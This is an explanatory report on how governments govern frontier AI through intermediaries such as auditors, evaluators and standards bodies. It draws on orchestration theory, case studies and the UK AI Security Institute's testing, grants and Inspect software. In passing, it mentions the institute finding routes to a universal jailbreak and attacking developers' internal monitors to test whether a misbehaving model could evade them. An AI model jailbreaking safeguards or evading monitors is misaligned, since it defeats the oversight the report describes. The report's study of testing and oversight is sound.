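# Orchestration of AI governance through regulatory intermediaries

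## Who oversees advanced AI and what an intermediary does

A regulatory intermediary is a third party that stands between a rule-maker and those the rules apply to, and helps to write, apply, check or enforce the rules. Accountants do this in company law, and testing laboratories do it in electrical safety. In AI governance, the intermediaries are a new and varied group of auditors, insurers, technical standards bodies, scientific panels and organisations that test models. Some work under a legal mandate. Others cooperate voluntarily with a public body that cannot command them, an arrangement that political scientists call orchestration.

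### Why governments need help

Most of this oversight concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore lose its frontier status as others improve. The paper uses capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk. This definition requires continued testing, so a government that wrote it into law would need testers before it could know which companies the law covered.

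Developers control almost everything a tester needs, including the trained model and the data, and they employ most of the people who understand either. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only "black-box" access, meaning that they sent queries and read the answers as any customer can. Company publications are not an adequate substitute, because outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Full publication would be unwise, since companies hold back details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, with good reason. Someone outside the company is therefore needed to see the material in confidence and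 report on it in public.

Governments sometimes test AI models themselves. The British and American governments both run institutes whose testing before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of this work, since most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt to each new kind of model. They would also rather not concentrate regulation, enforcement and auditing in the same hands. Their author list includes staff of Apollo Research and METR, which test models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, so some of them have a stake in who does the work. They do not want a purely private system, so under their plan public authorities would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work.

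Besides scarce expertise, a test requires computing power, datasets, scoring software and steady funding. Adan and colleagues find that these are largely held by the companies being evaluated or by institutions in a few well-resourced countries. Their opening example is a 2025 exercise in which several national AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record shows no Kenyan institution running a model. Kenya may still have been able to run one, but the exercise shows that a state can have its own institute and do real work in a test while others run the models.

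### Many bodies with a partial say

In most countries, and internationally, no single authority oversees advanced AI. Political scientists call this a polycentric system, in which several authorities work at different scales and have overlapping jurisdictions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which takes the idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, argues that such a system is resilient because one body can catch what another misses. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that different jurisdictions can try different rules and find out sooner what works locally, and that an interest group trying to influence the system in its favour has to win over many bodies instead of one.

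These advantages are theoretical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 144 bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and four in five are older than their AI mandate. Outside the reach of EU law and South Korea's 2025 Framework Act, models face almost no oversight before release. Seventeen of the jurisdictions have provisions on evaluation, but eleven of those rely mainly on self-assessment, in which developers test what they built or agencies test what they use. Overlap gives resilience only if at least one of the overlapping bodies can inspect what it oversees, and few of these bodies can.

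Intermediaries can supply some of what these bodies lack. Each kind brings something that a ministry would find hard to produce for itself:

- An evaluator tests what a model can do and how it behaves, with specialist staff whom a ministry could not easily recruit or retain.
- An auditor can read a developer's confidential records under contract and publish a conclusion that carries weight because the auditor belongs to neither the company nor the government.
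- A standards body gets competing firms, users and engineers to agree on technical detail far finer than a legislature could write.
- An expert panel lends a regulator the judgement of scientists who would never take a permanent government post.
- An insurer can charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it, without waiting for a new law.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports a proposal that companies that rent out computing power could also serve as intermediaries, since they could verify who their customers are, keep records of use and cut off customers who break the rules.

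### The regulator-intermediary-target model

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) gives the standard general account of what such third parties do. In the usual model of regulation, a regulator (R) makes a rule and a target (T) has to follow it (R → T). The paper adds an intermediary (I) between them (R → I → T). An intermediary is anyone who works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour, and may be a company, a charity, another public agency or even a state. The regulator can also be a private body rather than a government.

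A regulator accepts the complication of using an intermediary because the intermediary has something the regulator lacks or could get only at greater cost. It may have people on the ground and access to the target, or specialist knowledge. It may also have independence, which makes its findings credible, or a standing with the public or the industry that the regulator does not have. Which of these assets matter depends on the task. An organisation with excellent technical staff but no independence from the company it examines can advise, but it makes a poor monitor.

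An intermediary can take on tasks at every stage of a rule's life. It can translate a vague requirement into practical steps and train the target's staff in them. It can monitor compliance, settle disputes over what the rule means, and enforce it by publishing a failure or withdrawing a label. It can also tell the regulator which parts of the rule make no sense in practice, and this reporting gives it more influence than its formal position suggests. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) cites the auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council, a private scheme for sustainable fishing. The auditors became experts on the council's rules by applying them, and so came to influence what the council wrote next. The same could easily happen with AI, where the few organisations that know how to test a frontier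 model are the obvious ones to consult on what a testing rule should require.

The regulator may appoint an existing organisation as the intermediary or, if no suitable one exists, create one. It may instead order the target to hire one, just as company law requires companies to hire accountants. Appointments can also form a chain. In *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal describe how the US Food and Drug Administration uses private auditors to monitor food imports and empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors. Brès and colleagues distinguish official intermediaries, whom a recognised authority has endorsed, from unofficial ones such as activist groups, think tanks and consultants, who take up the work without being appointed.

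The choice matters because intermediaries have their own goals, as Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework*, their conclusion to the same collection of studies. A commercial auditor wants fees, and a campaigning group may want stricter rules than the regulator does. A target that selects and pays its intermediary can shop around for a lenient one, while a regulator that pays gains influence over findings that should be independent of it.

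Political scientists call the domination of one party by another capture, and adding an intermediary creates more ways for it to happen. With only two parties, the concern is that industry will capture the regulator. With three, industry can also capture the intermediary, the regulator can reduce the intermediary to a mouthpiece, or the intermediary can come to lead the regulator. Credit rating agencies are the standard cautionary example of an intermediary leading regulators. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck 2017) shows that regulators who had relied on the agencies' ratings for decades found it very hard to stop. The claim that polycentric systems resist capture also needs qualifying, because a company that may choose any one of several rival certifiers needs to win over only the weakest.

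### An everyday case: the laboratory that certifies electrical goods

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, requires independent approval for 39 types of product, including many kinds of electrical equipment. It leaves the testing to private laboratories, which it has recognised since the late 1980s. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain how the arrangement works.

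A manufacturer asks one or more laboratories for a price, then supplies samples and documents. The laboratory tests the product against a published safety standard. If the product passes, the laboratory certifies it and lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's registered mark on it. OSHA plays no part in these steps. When its inspectors later visit a workplace, they check whether the equipment carries a proper mark, and they can penalise an employer whose equipment does not.

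OSHA is the regulator here and the laboratory is the intermediary. The target is harder to identify, because the manufacturer has to change its conduct for the goods to be safe, but OSHA has authority only over employers and cannot order a manufacturer to certify anything. Manufacturers seek certification because their customers are mostly employers who must buy approved equipment. A regulator can therefore influence a firm outside its legal authority if it has real power over someone the firm depends on.

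Specialist organisations, not OSHA, write the test standards, normally with input from industry, experts, users and public authorities. That makes them intermediaries too, in rule-writing. OSHA keeps control over who may certify. eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, the regulation behind the programme, requires a laboratory to be completely independent of the manufacturers whose goods it tests and of the employers who must use them. The laboratory must also inspect production runs at the factory to check that the goods meet the same standard as the tested sample. OSHA's recognition lasts five years, and the agency audits the laboratories during that time, at their expense.

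Complete independence is somewhat hard to reconcile with a system in which manufacturers pay the laboratories. Regular audits and the threat of losing recognition are meant to counter the manufacturers' influence. In answers archived in 2012, OSHA described recognition as an acknowledgment of competence and denied that it was a grant of government authority. The laboratories received no public subsidy and were liable for their own mistakes.

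### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying a product

In the electrical case, the laboratory tests a sample and certifies the product, and OSHA audits the laboratory. People who write about AI often confuse testing, certification and auditing, which differ in what the examiner looks at and in what a reader may conclude from the result.

| | Evaluation | Audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
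| What the examiner looks at | A model or system | An organisation's conduct and claims | A product |
| What the examiner compares it with | Sometimes a threshold, often nothing | Stated criteria, such as a law or the company's own policy | A published standard |
| What comes out | A measurement or description | A conclusion, with some degree of assurance | A certificate or mark |
| Electrical counterpart | The laboratory tests a sample | OSHA audits the laboratory | The laboratory authorises its mark |

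Adan and colleagues define AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. The methods include benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Evaluators may find that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, but they need not decide whether that is acceptable.

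Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit can therefore cover much that testing a model cannot. A model might do well on every safety test while its developer secures the model files poorly, runs a more dangerous version internally, or pressures safety staff to approve a release early. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by the part that was tested. Audits can also miss problems, because a company can comply fully with a policy that is too weak.

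Audits also vary in how much trust they deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they consider the most rigorous level in practice as of early 2026, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

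Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) counts evaluations and red-teaming as audits of models, so it describes Apollo Research and METR as private auditors and government AI safety institutes as public ones. In the narrower sense, most of that work is evaluation. The label matters once a law requires an "audit", because a developer could then submit test results when the legislature meant an inspection of the developer's conduct.

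Evaluation and auditing also require different access. Some evaluations need only black-box access. Others need access to the model's internal workings, which at most means its weights (the numbers set by training) and the ability to retrain it. Auditors also need governance records and interviews with staff. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) therefore calls for competent, independent auditors and for regulation that entitles them to see proprietary information and gives them the means to report their findings to the public.

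Certification has the most demanding preconditions. It needs a settled standard, and the product on sale must match the one the laboratory tested. Factory inspections can check this match well enough for a heater. A frontier model often doesn't match the tested version, because its developer can change it after release while customers keep using it under the same name. In their survey of practice at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that standards for assessing frontier AI were still at an early stage and that companies often updated their systems without having outside assessors review them again. They warn that a finding can go out of date within days or weeks, and recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

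## Orchestration theory: how a public body steers without commanding

Orchestration theory grew out of the question of how international organisations influence companies and governments when most of them have little money and few powers of command. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, examined the voluntary standards that companies and campaign groups had begun to write for international business after treaties failed to regulate it adequately. They concluded that governments and international bodies were doing too little to strengthen the better standards, a shortfall they called an "orchestration deficit".

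In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) later defined orchestration in a way that fits national governments equally well. An orchestrator enlists an intermediary that is free to refuse, and the two work towards a goal they share. Charities and city mayors can orchestrate too, but in AI governance the orchestrator is usually a public body. Orchestration involves the same three parties as the regulator-intermediary-target model, but the orchestrator cannot give the intermediary orders.

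### Four modes of governance

A governor, meaning anyone who tries to steer the conduct of others, can deal with the target directly or go through a third party, and it can compel the party it deals with or only induce it. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, collects case studies of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the G20. Its last chapter, *Orchestrating global governance*, contrasts orchestration with three other modes of governance.

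| | Hard: the governor can compel | Soft: the governor can only induce |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the governor deals with the target | Hierarchy: a ministry makes a binding rule and fines companies that break it | Collaboration: a ministry and some companies agree on voluntary commitments |
| Indirect: the governor works through a third party | Delegation: a ministry hires an inspectorate under a mandate it can enforce or withdraw | Orchestration: a ministry helps a willing organisation to write a standard and promote it |

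In the bottom row, "hard" and "soft" describe the governor's hold over the intermediary. The intermediary may still be strict with the target.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) moved from collaboration to orchestration in the 1990s. *Orchestrating Global Solution Networks* (Abbott and Hale, 2014) recounts how UNEP spent several years urging companies directly to report on their social and environmental record, with limited success. It then joined two American non-profits in setting up the Global Reporting Initiative, a network of companies, investors, unions and campaigners. The network wrote a reporting standard that more than 1,800 companies were using by 2014, although UNEP had no authority over any of them.

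Real arrangements often fall between categories. OSHA's relationship with the American laboratories that certify electrical goods is closer to delegation than to orchestration, because OSHA can withdraw the recognition their certification business depends on.

### The techniques

An orchestrator usually starts by convening, which means bringing the relevant people together. For the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which publishes what oil and mining companies pay to governments, Britain's development ministry convened oil companies, campaigners and governments from rich and poor countries. The ministry exercised control through its choice of whom to invite, because only the invited organisations helped frame the scheme.

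Once people are talking, the orchestrator can set the agenda. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, guided a group of large banks towards social and environmental safeguards that parallel its own, and the two sides still met regularly to keep their safeguards aligned. An orchestrator can also make its support depend on fixed criteria. Abbott and Snidal call this "directive" orchestration, as opposed to the "facilitative" kind, which relies on help and encouragement. The UN's register of voluntary climate commitments is directive, though Abbott notes in *Orchestration*, a chapter on climate governance, that the organisers have not always enforced the criteria vigorously.

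Material assistance often takes forms other than money, because most international orchestrators have little to give and because paying someone to perform a defined service is closer to delegation. UNEP gave the Global Reporting Initiative administrative help and persuaded the Dutch government to host its staff. The World Bank offered oil companies technical knowledge about capturing and selling the gas that they would otherwise burn off at the well. It helped only with projects that put the gas to use, so the assistance also steered the companies.

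Endorsement takes almost no resources and can matter more than any of these other measures. The UN hosted the launch of the Global Reporting Initiative at the General Assembly, and later gave it such broad support that its method became the de facto world standard. A respected public body can give new organisations the recognition they quickly need. Endorsement also favours one organisation over its rivals. Abbott and Hale hope that rivals will compete to deserve it, especially if the orchestrator publishes its criteria, but an orchestrator with poor judgement could just as easily entrench a weak standard.

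The remaining technique is coordination, which orchestrators use when several intermediaries interfere with each other or leave gaps. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a malaria partnership with more than 500 members. Abbott found that orchestrators in climate governance had put much more effort into starting and shaping initiatives than into coordinating them.

Of the 223 international networks whose origins Abbott and Hale could determine, orchestrators had helped to create 53. Six organisations, including the British and American governments, helped to create 42 of those. Hale and Roger (2014), in *Orchestration and transnational climate governance*, found that orchestrators had helped to create nearly a third of cross-border climate initiatives. Abbott and Hale conclude that many more organisations should try orchestration, but the same numbers could also mean that few organisations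 are capable of it.

### When orchestration is likely

A governor orchestrates mainly because it lacks legal authority or expertise. Powerful states also do it when a binding rule would meet too much political resistance, since a formal grant of authority often needs approval from people who can block it. Orchestration attracts less attention than such a grant. Abbott and colleagues describe how the WHO built networks that gathered online news of disease outbreaks, although some member states wanted to remain the only source of such reports. By the time those states noticed, the networks had proved useful against the SARS epidemic, and the states accepted them.

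Suitable intermediaries must exist, or the orchestrator must be able to create them. If there are many, a governor can choose between delegation and orchestration. Having few weakens delegation more than orchestration, because the threat to replace a poor performer is not credible. Governments seldom cancel weapons contracts despite delays and cost overruns, since changing supplier would be expensive and embarrassing. They formally delegate to these suppliers but in practice have to persuade them. The same could happen to any government that hires one of the few organisations able to test a frontier model.

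The orchestrator and the intermediary must also have roughly the same goals. Their priorities and tactics can differ, as they always will in a network with many members, but the intermediary needs its own reason to do the work.

Finally, others in the field must treat the orchestrator as the natural place to turn, which political scientists call focality. Tine Hanrieder's chapter *WHO orchestrates?* compares the WHO's work in disease surveillance with its work in technical assistance, and argues that focality is critical for recruiting new intermediaries. The WHO's formal position has not changed, but Abbott and Hale observe that the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have drawn attention away from it.

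A British failure shows how much focality and legitimacy matter. In 2009 the Department of Energy and Climate Change worried that some companies were selling worthless carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere that are meant to cancel out the buyer's own emissions. It created a body to award a quality mark to good ones. The government had money, a cooperative culture and several successful climate networks behind it. Yet the scheme closed after two years. Abbott and Hale give three reasons:

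- Its standard excluded some of the leading private standards, which many sellers considered better than the government's.
- People in the market doubted that the scheme understood how offsets worked.
- Industry associations had already become the recognised authorities on the subject, so few looked to the department for guidance.

### How the logic differs from delegation

Political scientists usually analyse delegation with principal-agent theory, in which a principal hires an agent and then tries to stop it from shirking. Abbott and colleagues argue that this theory applies to fewer cases than its users suppose, because it requires a principal that can grant authority and take it back without too much difficulty. Orchestration, by contrast, does not begin with a grant of authority.

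| Step | Delegation | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the third party | The principal looks for ability and relies on the contract to deal with differing goals | The orchestrator looks for shared goals and may have to accept less ability |
| Starting work | The principal grants authority for defined tasks | The orchestrator persuades the intermediary and offers support |
| Keeping it on course | The principal monitors, pays and punishes | The orchestrator attaches conditions to its support and tries to shape the intermediary's priorities |
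| Typical failure | The agent is able but unwilling | The intermediary is willing but unable |
| Last resort | The principal revokes the authority | The orchestrator stops its support, and the intermediary may carry on without it |

Water supply shows how delegation typically fails. From the 1980s, many towns hired private firms under contracts that specified the price and quality of the water and the upkeep of the pipes. The firms knew how to run a water system but kept spending too little on maintenance, and many towns eventually took over the work again.

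In Kosovo after the war, by contrast, the local organisations keenest to help foreign donors reconcile ethnic groups had little influence. They had members from several groups and refused to take sides, so people on every side despised them. The donors could have made them more influential by encouraging them to pick a side, but that would have defeated the purpose. No contract would have helped, since the organisations were already doing their best.

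A governor that looks only for laziness will spend its effort in the wrong place. Closer monitoring catches a lazy contractor, but an intermediary that lacks skill or standing needs help, and sometimes no amount of help is enough.

### The competence-control trade-off

Governors want intermediaries that are both highly capable and easy to steer. They can rarely have both because of the competence-control trade-off, which means that the more capable and independent an intermediary is, the harder it is to control.

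Part of the reason is that an intermediary with abilities nobody else has is difficult to replace and knows it, which gives it power. A public body's support can even create the problem. After 1992, many European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions that foreigners could not easily buy. As the banks grew, they came to depend less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many of the large ones lobbied for European supervision against the wishes of the governments that had promoted them.

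Control can also destroy what made the intermediary useful. A central bank makes a promise of low inflation believable only if ministers cannot easily overrule the bank. States admit International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors because no single state appears to direct them. If a government could rewrite an outside evaluator's findings, readers would have little reason to trust them more than the government's own statements, however expert the evaluator.

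*The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), a later book by the same four theorists, centres the theory on this trade-off between competence and control. A governor can choose how to balance the two, and may change that balance over time, but it cannot avoid the trade-off. The book also adds two mixed forms. In trusteeship, the governor formally grants authority and then gives up most of its control, as with a central bank. In co-optation, it enlists someone who already has power and afterwards controls them by force or sanction. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* had already given an example of co-optation from colonial Sierra Leone, where the British first courted local rulers and later suppressed those who would not cooperate.

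### The shadow of hierarchy

The theory so far explains why an intermediary cooperates, but is less good at explaining why the target does, particularly when the target is a rich company with something to lose. Abbott and Hale admit that powerful targets that firmly resist can defeat soft methods altogether.

Companies often cooperate with a voluntary scheme because they expect binding rules or penalties if they refuse. Political scientists call this credible prospect the shadow of hierarchy, an older idea that Fritz Scharpf's work on negotiation in government made familiar. A government need not pass the law, but companies must believe that it could and would.

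A government can threaten the target with legislation and still be orchestrating, provided the intermediary takes part voluntarily. For example, an independent laboratory might volunteer to test products while manufacturers submit to the tests for fear of legislation. If the government can also threaten the laboratory, the relationship moves towards delegation. Abbott and colleagues make a similar point about national federations of employers or unions in some countries, which are formally private but owe part of their authority to the state.

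Governments often orchestrate because they cannot pass a law, and companies can see this. The threat of legislation is then weakest where the government most needs it. It also fades if an election or a court ruling makes legislation unlikely, even if the voluntary scheme stays the same.

### The UN's climate initiatives as a test

The UN cannot order companies to cut emissions, so its climate work is a fair test of orchestration with almost no shadow of hierarchy. In 2014 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon invited governments, companies, cities and campaigners to a summit in New York and asked them to announce new initiatives. They announced 52, with almost 1,000 participants. In *Effective and geographically balanced?*, Chan, Falkner and colleagues (2016) examined how the initiatives were doing a little over a year later.

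It was too early to measure emissions, and most of the initiatives did not aim to cut them directly. The researchers instead classified each initiative under up to three of 12 functions, such as training or spreading knowledge. They recorded what each initiative had produced, using public documents and a survey that 25 of the 52 answered, and checked whether this output matched its functions. An initiative for training local groups, for instance, should have produced courses or training materials.

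By this measure, 29% of the initiatives had produced something for all their main functions, 36% had done so for some, and 35% had produced nothing relevant or nothing at all. Chan and colleagues compare this favourably with the partnerships from a UN summit in 2002, 43% of which were still performing poorly after eight years. The newer initiatives had much less time, but the difference is modest, and some of the best performers had existed before the later summit.

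The failures followed a pattern the theory would predict. More than half of the initiatives had no dedicated staff or secretariat. Of the 14 that aimed to raise or provide money, only four had raised or distributed any. Nearly 90% of the energy initiatives had produced relevant work, and two of them could draw on the staff of an established international agency. Among initiatives to help people cope with climate change, 71% had produced nothing yet. Some of these probably needed more time, but many of the intermediaries seem to have been willing to do the work but unable to.

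The orchestrated initiatives also shifted towards the places where work was easiest. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries made up nearly half of the countries where the initiatives said they would work, but only 37% of those where they produced anything. Although the summit emphasised private action, businesses led only 13% of the initiatives, while UN agencies and other international organisations led half.

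Judging a project by its products is generous, because a workshop counts even if nobody acts on it. *Effective governance of transnational adaptation initiatives*, which assesses projects for adapting to climate change, reports that almost two-thirds were highly effective at producing what they had promised, but only a third were highly effective at changing what people did. Strong leadership and orchestration were among the main factors behind success. This gives the theory some support, though projects that attract strong leaders may differ in other ways.

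Ten years on, the system is much larger. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Yearbook of Global Climate Action 2025* (2025) reports that the number of companies, cities and other actors on its register rose from about 18,000 in 2020 to over 43,000 in 2025. It is less clear whether the initiatives perform better. *Feedback to the Climate High-Level Champions and the Marrakech Partnership* (Chan, Boran and colleagues, August 2025) reported from preliminary data that performance had not markedly improved. The researchers attributed this to weak tracking, which had let failing initiatives go unnoticed, and urged the organisers to phase those out. Later that year, *Ten Years of Global Climate Action* (Chan, Glass and colleagues, 2025) reported improving effectiveness in a sample of 387 initiatives. Some researchers worked on both, so the trend evidently depends on which initiatives are counted and how.

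According to a separate count by the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a research institute in New Delhi, about half of the initiatives that began after the Paris Agreement had met their goals or were still active (*10 years since Paris, experts urge COP30 in Belém to turn pledges into action*, 2025). Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reported from the same analysis that only 5% had met their goals, so nearly all of that half were still active but had not met theirs.

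None of these studies establishes what would have happened without the UN's efforts, so they cannot show how much orchestration achieved. They are strong evidence that a body with prestige and no power can persuade thousands of organisations to sign up, but much weaker evidence that it can get them to do what they committed to.

### Limits, and what the theorists reply

Intermediaries take part voluntarily. One may leave openly, or stay and make only token efforts, and the orchestrator can do little except withdraw its support. If the partners are willing but ineffective, orchestration becomes whitewashing, a mere show of governance. Abbott and colleagues concede these problems but argue that, where delegation is not possible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and that by this standard even a fairly ineffective arrangement may be the best available.

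This is a good defence of the UN, which cannot regulate companies. It is weaker for a national government, which may be able to legislate but prefer not to. It also depends on weak orchestration being harmless. A busy voluntary scheme could help prevent a law that would otherwise have passed, by persuading legislators that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

The theorists argue that orchestrators don't have to depend on whatever intermediaries they can find, because they can create new ones, as UNEP has done many times. But a new organisation does not automatically have expertise or a reputation. For example, the market ignored the British offset scheme, even though it was built for its purpose.

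Orchestration is harder to defend on accountability. Voters can in principle hold a minister responsible for an agent the minister can dismiss, but they have no such hold over an independent body that cooperates by choice. A government could also use such a body to pursue aims outside its own mandate. Orchestration's low profile helped the WHO get around reluctant member states, but this is much less attractive to anyone who agrees with those states. Bäckstrand and Kuyper judged the UN's climate orchestration by democratic values and found substantial deficits.

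Abbott and colleagues reply that accountability through delegation is often fictitious too, especially when authority passes through many actors. They add that orchestration has merits on other views of legitimacy, because partners who depend on each other restrain each other and have to give reasons. This is true of the orchestrator and the intermediary, but it does not help an outsider who wants to know which of them to blame.

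Orchestration theorists expect the approach to fail when the work would expose the intermediary to heavy losses. In Renaissance Italy, cities that relied on mercenary captains could not make them fight battles that might destroy their companies. In early modern states that left tax collection to unpaid local notables, the notables did not tax themselves. Abbott and colleagues recommend delegating such work, paying those who do it and penalizing those who refuse. An AI evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access faces a smaller version of the captains' problem, since it could lose that access by publishing findings the developer wants kept private.

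### Questions to put to any case

The theory and its record suggest five questions about any public body that works through others:

1. What can the public body not do for itself, and what does it have that an intermediary would want?
2. Why does the intermediary take part, and what would it lose by reporting bad news?
3. Could the public body replace the intermediary, and could the intermediary carry on without the public body?
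4. What happens to a developer that refuses to cooperate, and does the developer believe it?
5. Who checks whether anyone's conduct has changed, and who has to answer for it if nothing has?

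## The UK AI Security Institute as convenor, funder and tester

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests frontier models, usually before their release, but has no legal power to demand access to them. It also gives software, money and contacts to outside researchers, who are free to ignore it. In orchestration theory, this support counts as orchestration, while the testing is mostly collaboration because the institute deals directly with developers and relies on their consent.

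### A research body without legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (AISI, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*). Britain's science department had employed one AI researcher that June. Within a year the institute had more than 30, according to an AISI progress report (2024). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that governments could not regulate AI well until they understood it better. It gave the institute the job of informing policy in Britain and abroad and supplying technical tools for regulation. The institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then its director, links the new name to a more focused remit.

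By mid-2026 the institute had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, according to AISI. Its senior scientists had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain shows that a rich and determined government can hire enough specialists even at lower salaries than companies pay, though Brundage and colleagues doubted that most governments could.

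The institute has money and staff but no authority over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this.

The institute is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but its ties to the prime minister have grown closer. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a prime minister's AI Taskforce. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the institute's chief technology officer would also be the taskforce's security adviser. These ties help the institute, which has to rely on persuasion, because developers have reason to want to be heard at the top of government. They also make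 it harder for the institute to present its findings as independent of government policy.

### What developers get from the testing

By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release. DSIT (2026) says in its annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

A company that hands over an unreleased model risks a leak or an embarrassing finding, but the institute's specialist testers may find a problem before the public does. Beaumont reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different requests. The institute can also draw on national security information, which it gives as a reason for having state evaluators as well as private ones.

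For some of its work, AISI has much deeper access than the black-box access that most outside evaluators had at the end of 2025. In July 2026, AISI described how its staff had attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, to test whether a misbehaving model could evade them.

This is good evidence that developers find the testing useful, but weaker evidence of how much safer it makes the models. A count of vulnerabilities does not show how serious they were or how many the developers would have found themselves.

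### Inspect, the shared testing software

In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it runs its evaluations on, for anyone to use and adapt. An evaluator supplies the tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect gives the tasks to a model, lets it use tools or hold a conversation over several turns, and can use another model to grade the results.

The institute has steadily added to its testing tools. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made evaluations. In August 2025 it released a toolkit for building sandboxes, sealed environments where an AI agent can act without reaching other systems. In autumn 2026 it added a tool that saves computing power by stopping a test once the result is precise enough.

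Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. Beaumont reports that companies and academics also use the wider family of tools.

Inspect is material assistance that costs the institute little per user and steers its users towards a particular way of working. It eases the shortage of scoring software that Adan and colleagues described, but not the shortage of computing power.

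The institute has influence here without control, because users can keep their copies of the software and continue using it if the institute changes course or closes. Sharing a tool makes it easier for evaluators to repeat each other's tests, but an error in the software could distort many evaluators' results at once.

### Grants and commissioned work

The institute says its grant funding totals more than £15 million. In October 2024 it invited academics, companies and civil society groups to apply for up to £200,000 each for work on "systemic" safety, which concerns how society copes with AI as well as how models behave. It announced 20 recipients in April 2025.

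The larger Alignment Project pays for research on how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. In February 2026, AISI announced the programme's first 60 projects, and new partners joined, bringing the total funding to £27 million. The institute is therefore also using its standing to attract other funders to the subject it has chosen.

According to Beaumont, the 2025 funding programmes drew thousands of proposals. Because applicants far outnumber awards, the institute can pick researchers who already share its goals, as the theory recommends, and can decide which lines of research will grow. However, the grants do little to create new overseers, since a researcher with a better method still needs a developer's permission to try it on an unreleased model.

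Some of the institute's spending is closer to delegation, because the institute specified the work and paid for the result. It paid Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about how far AI might automate their work, and it has offered bounties for new evaluations.

### Convening researchers and developers

The institute coordinated the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and appeared in interim form in May 2024. That autumn it brought AI companies and researchers together at an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state what they will do as their models become more dangerous. It also helped to launch an international network of similar institutes. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently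 need, and explained how it would work with industry to develop them. The institute can't impose these practices, though it can get competing developers to discuss them.

The institute also signs agreements with individual companies. Beaumont says that a partnership with Google DeepMind, signed in late 2025, provides for shared data and joint publications. One subject of the partnership is monitoring a model's written reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere agreed to work with the institute in broader memorandums of understanding with the British government, though such memorandums are not normally enforceable. In 2026 the institute added partnerships with Microsoft and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices.

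### The roadmap for third-party assurance

Separately from the institute, the government wants a private market in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and vouching for them. Its 2025 *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* sets out its plans. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the roadmap aims to professionalise the market and includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new technology.

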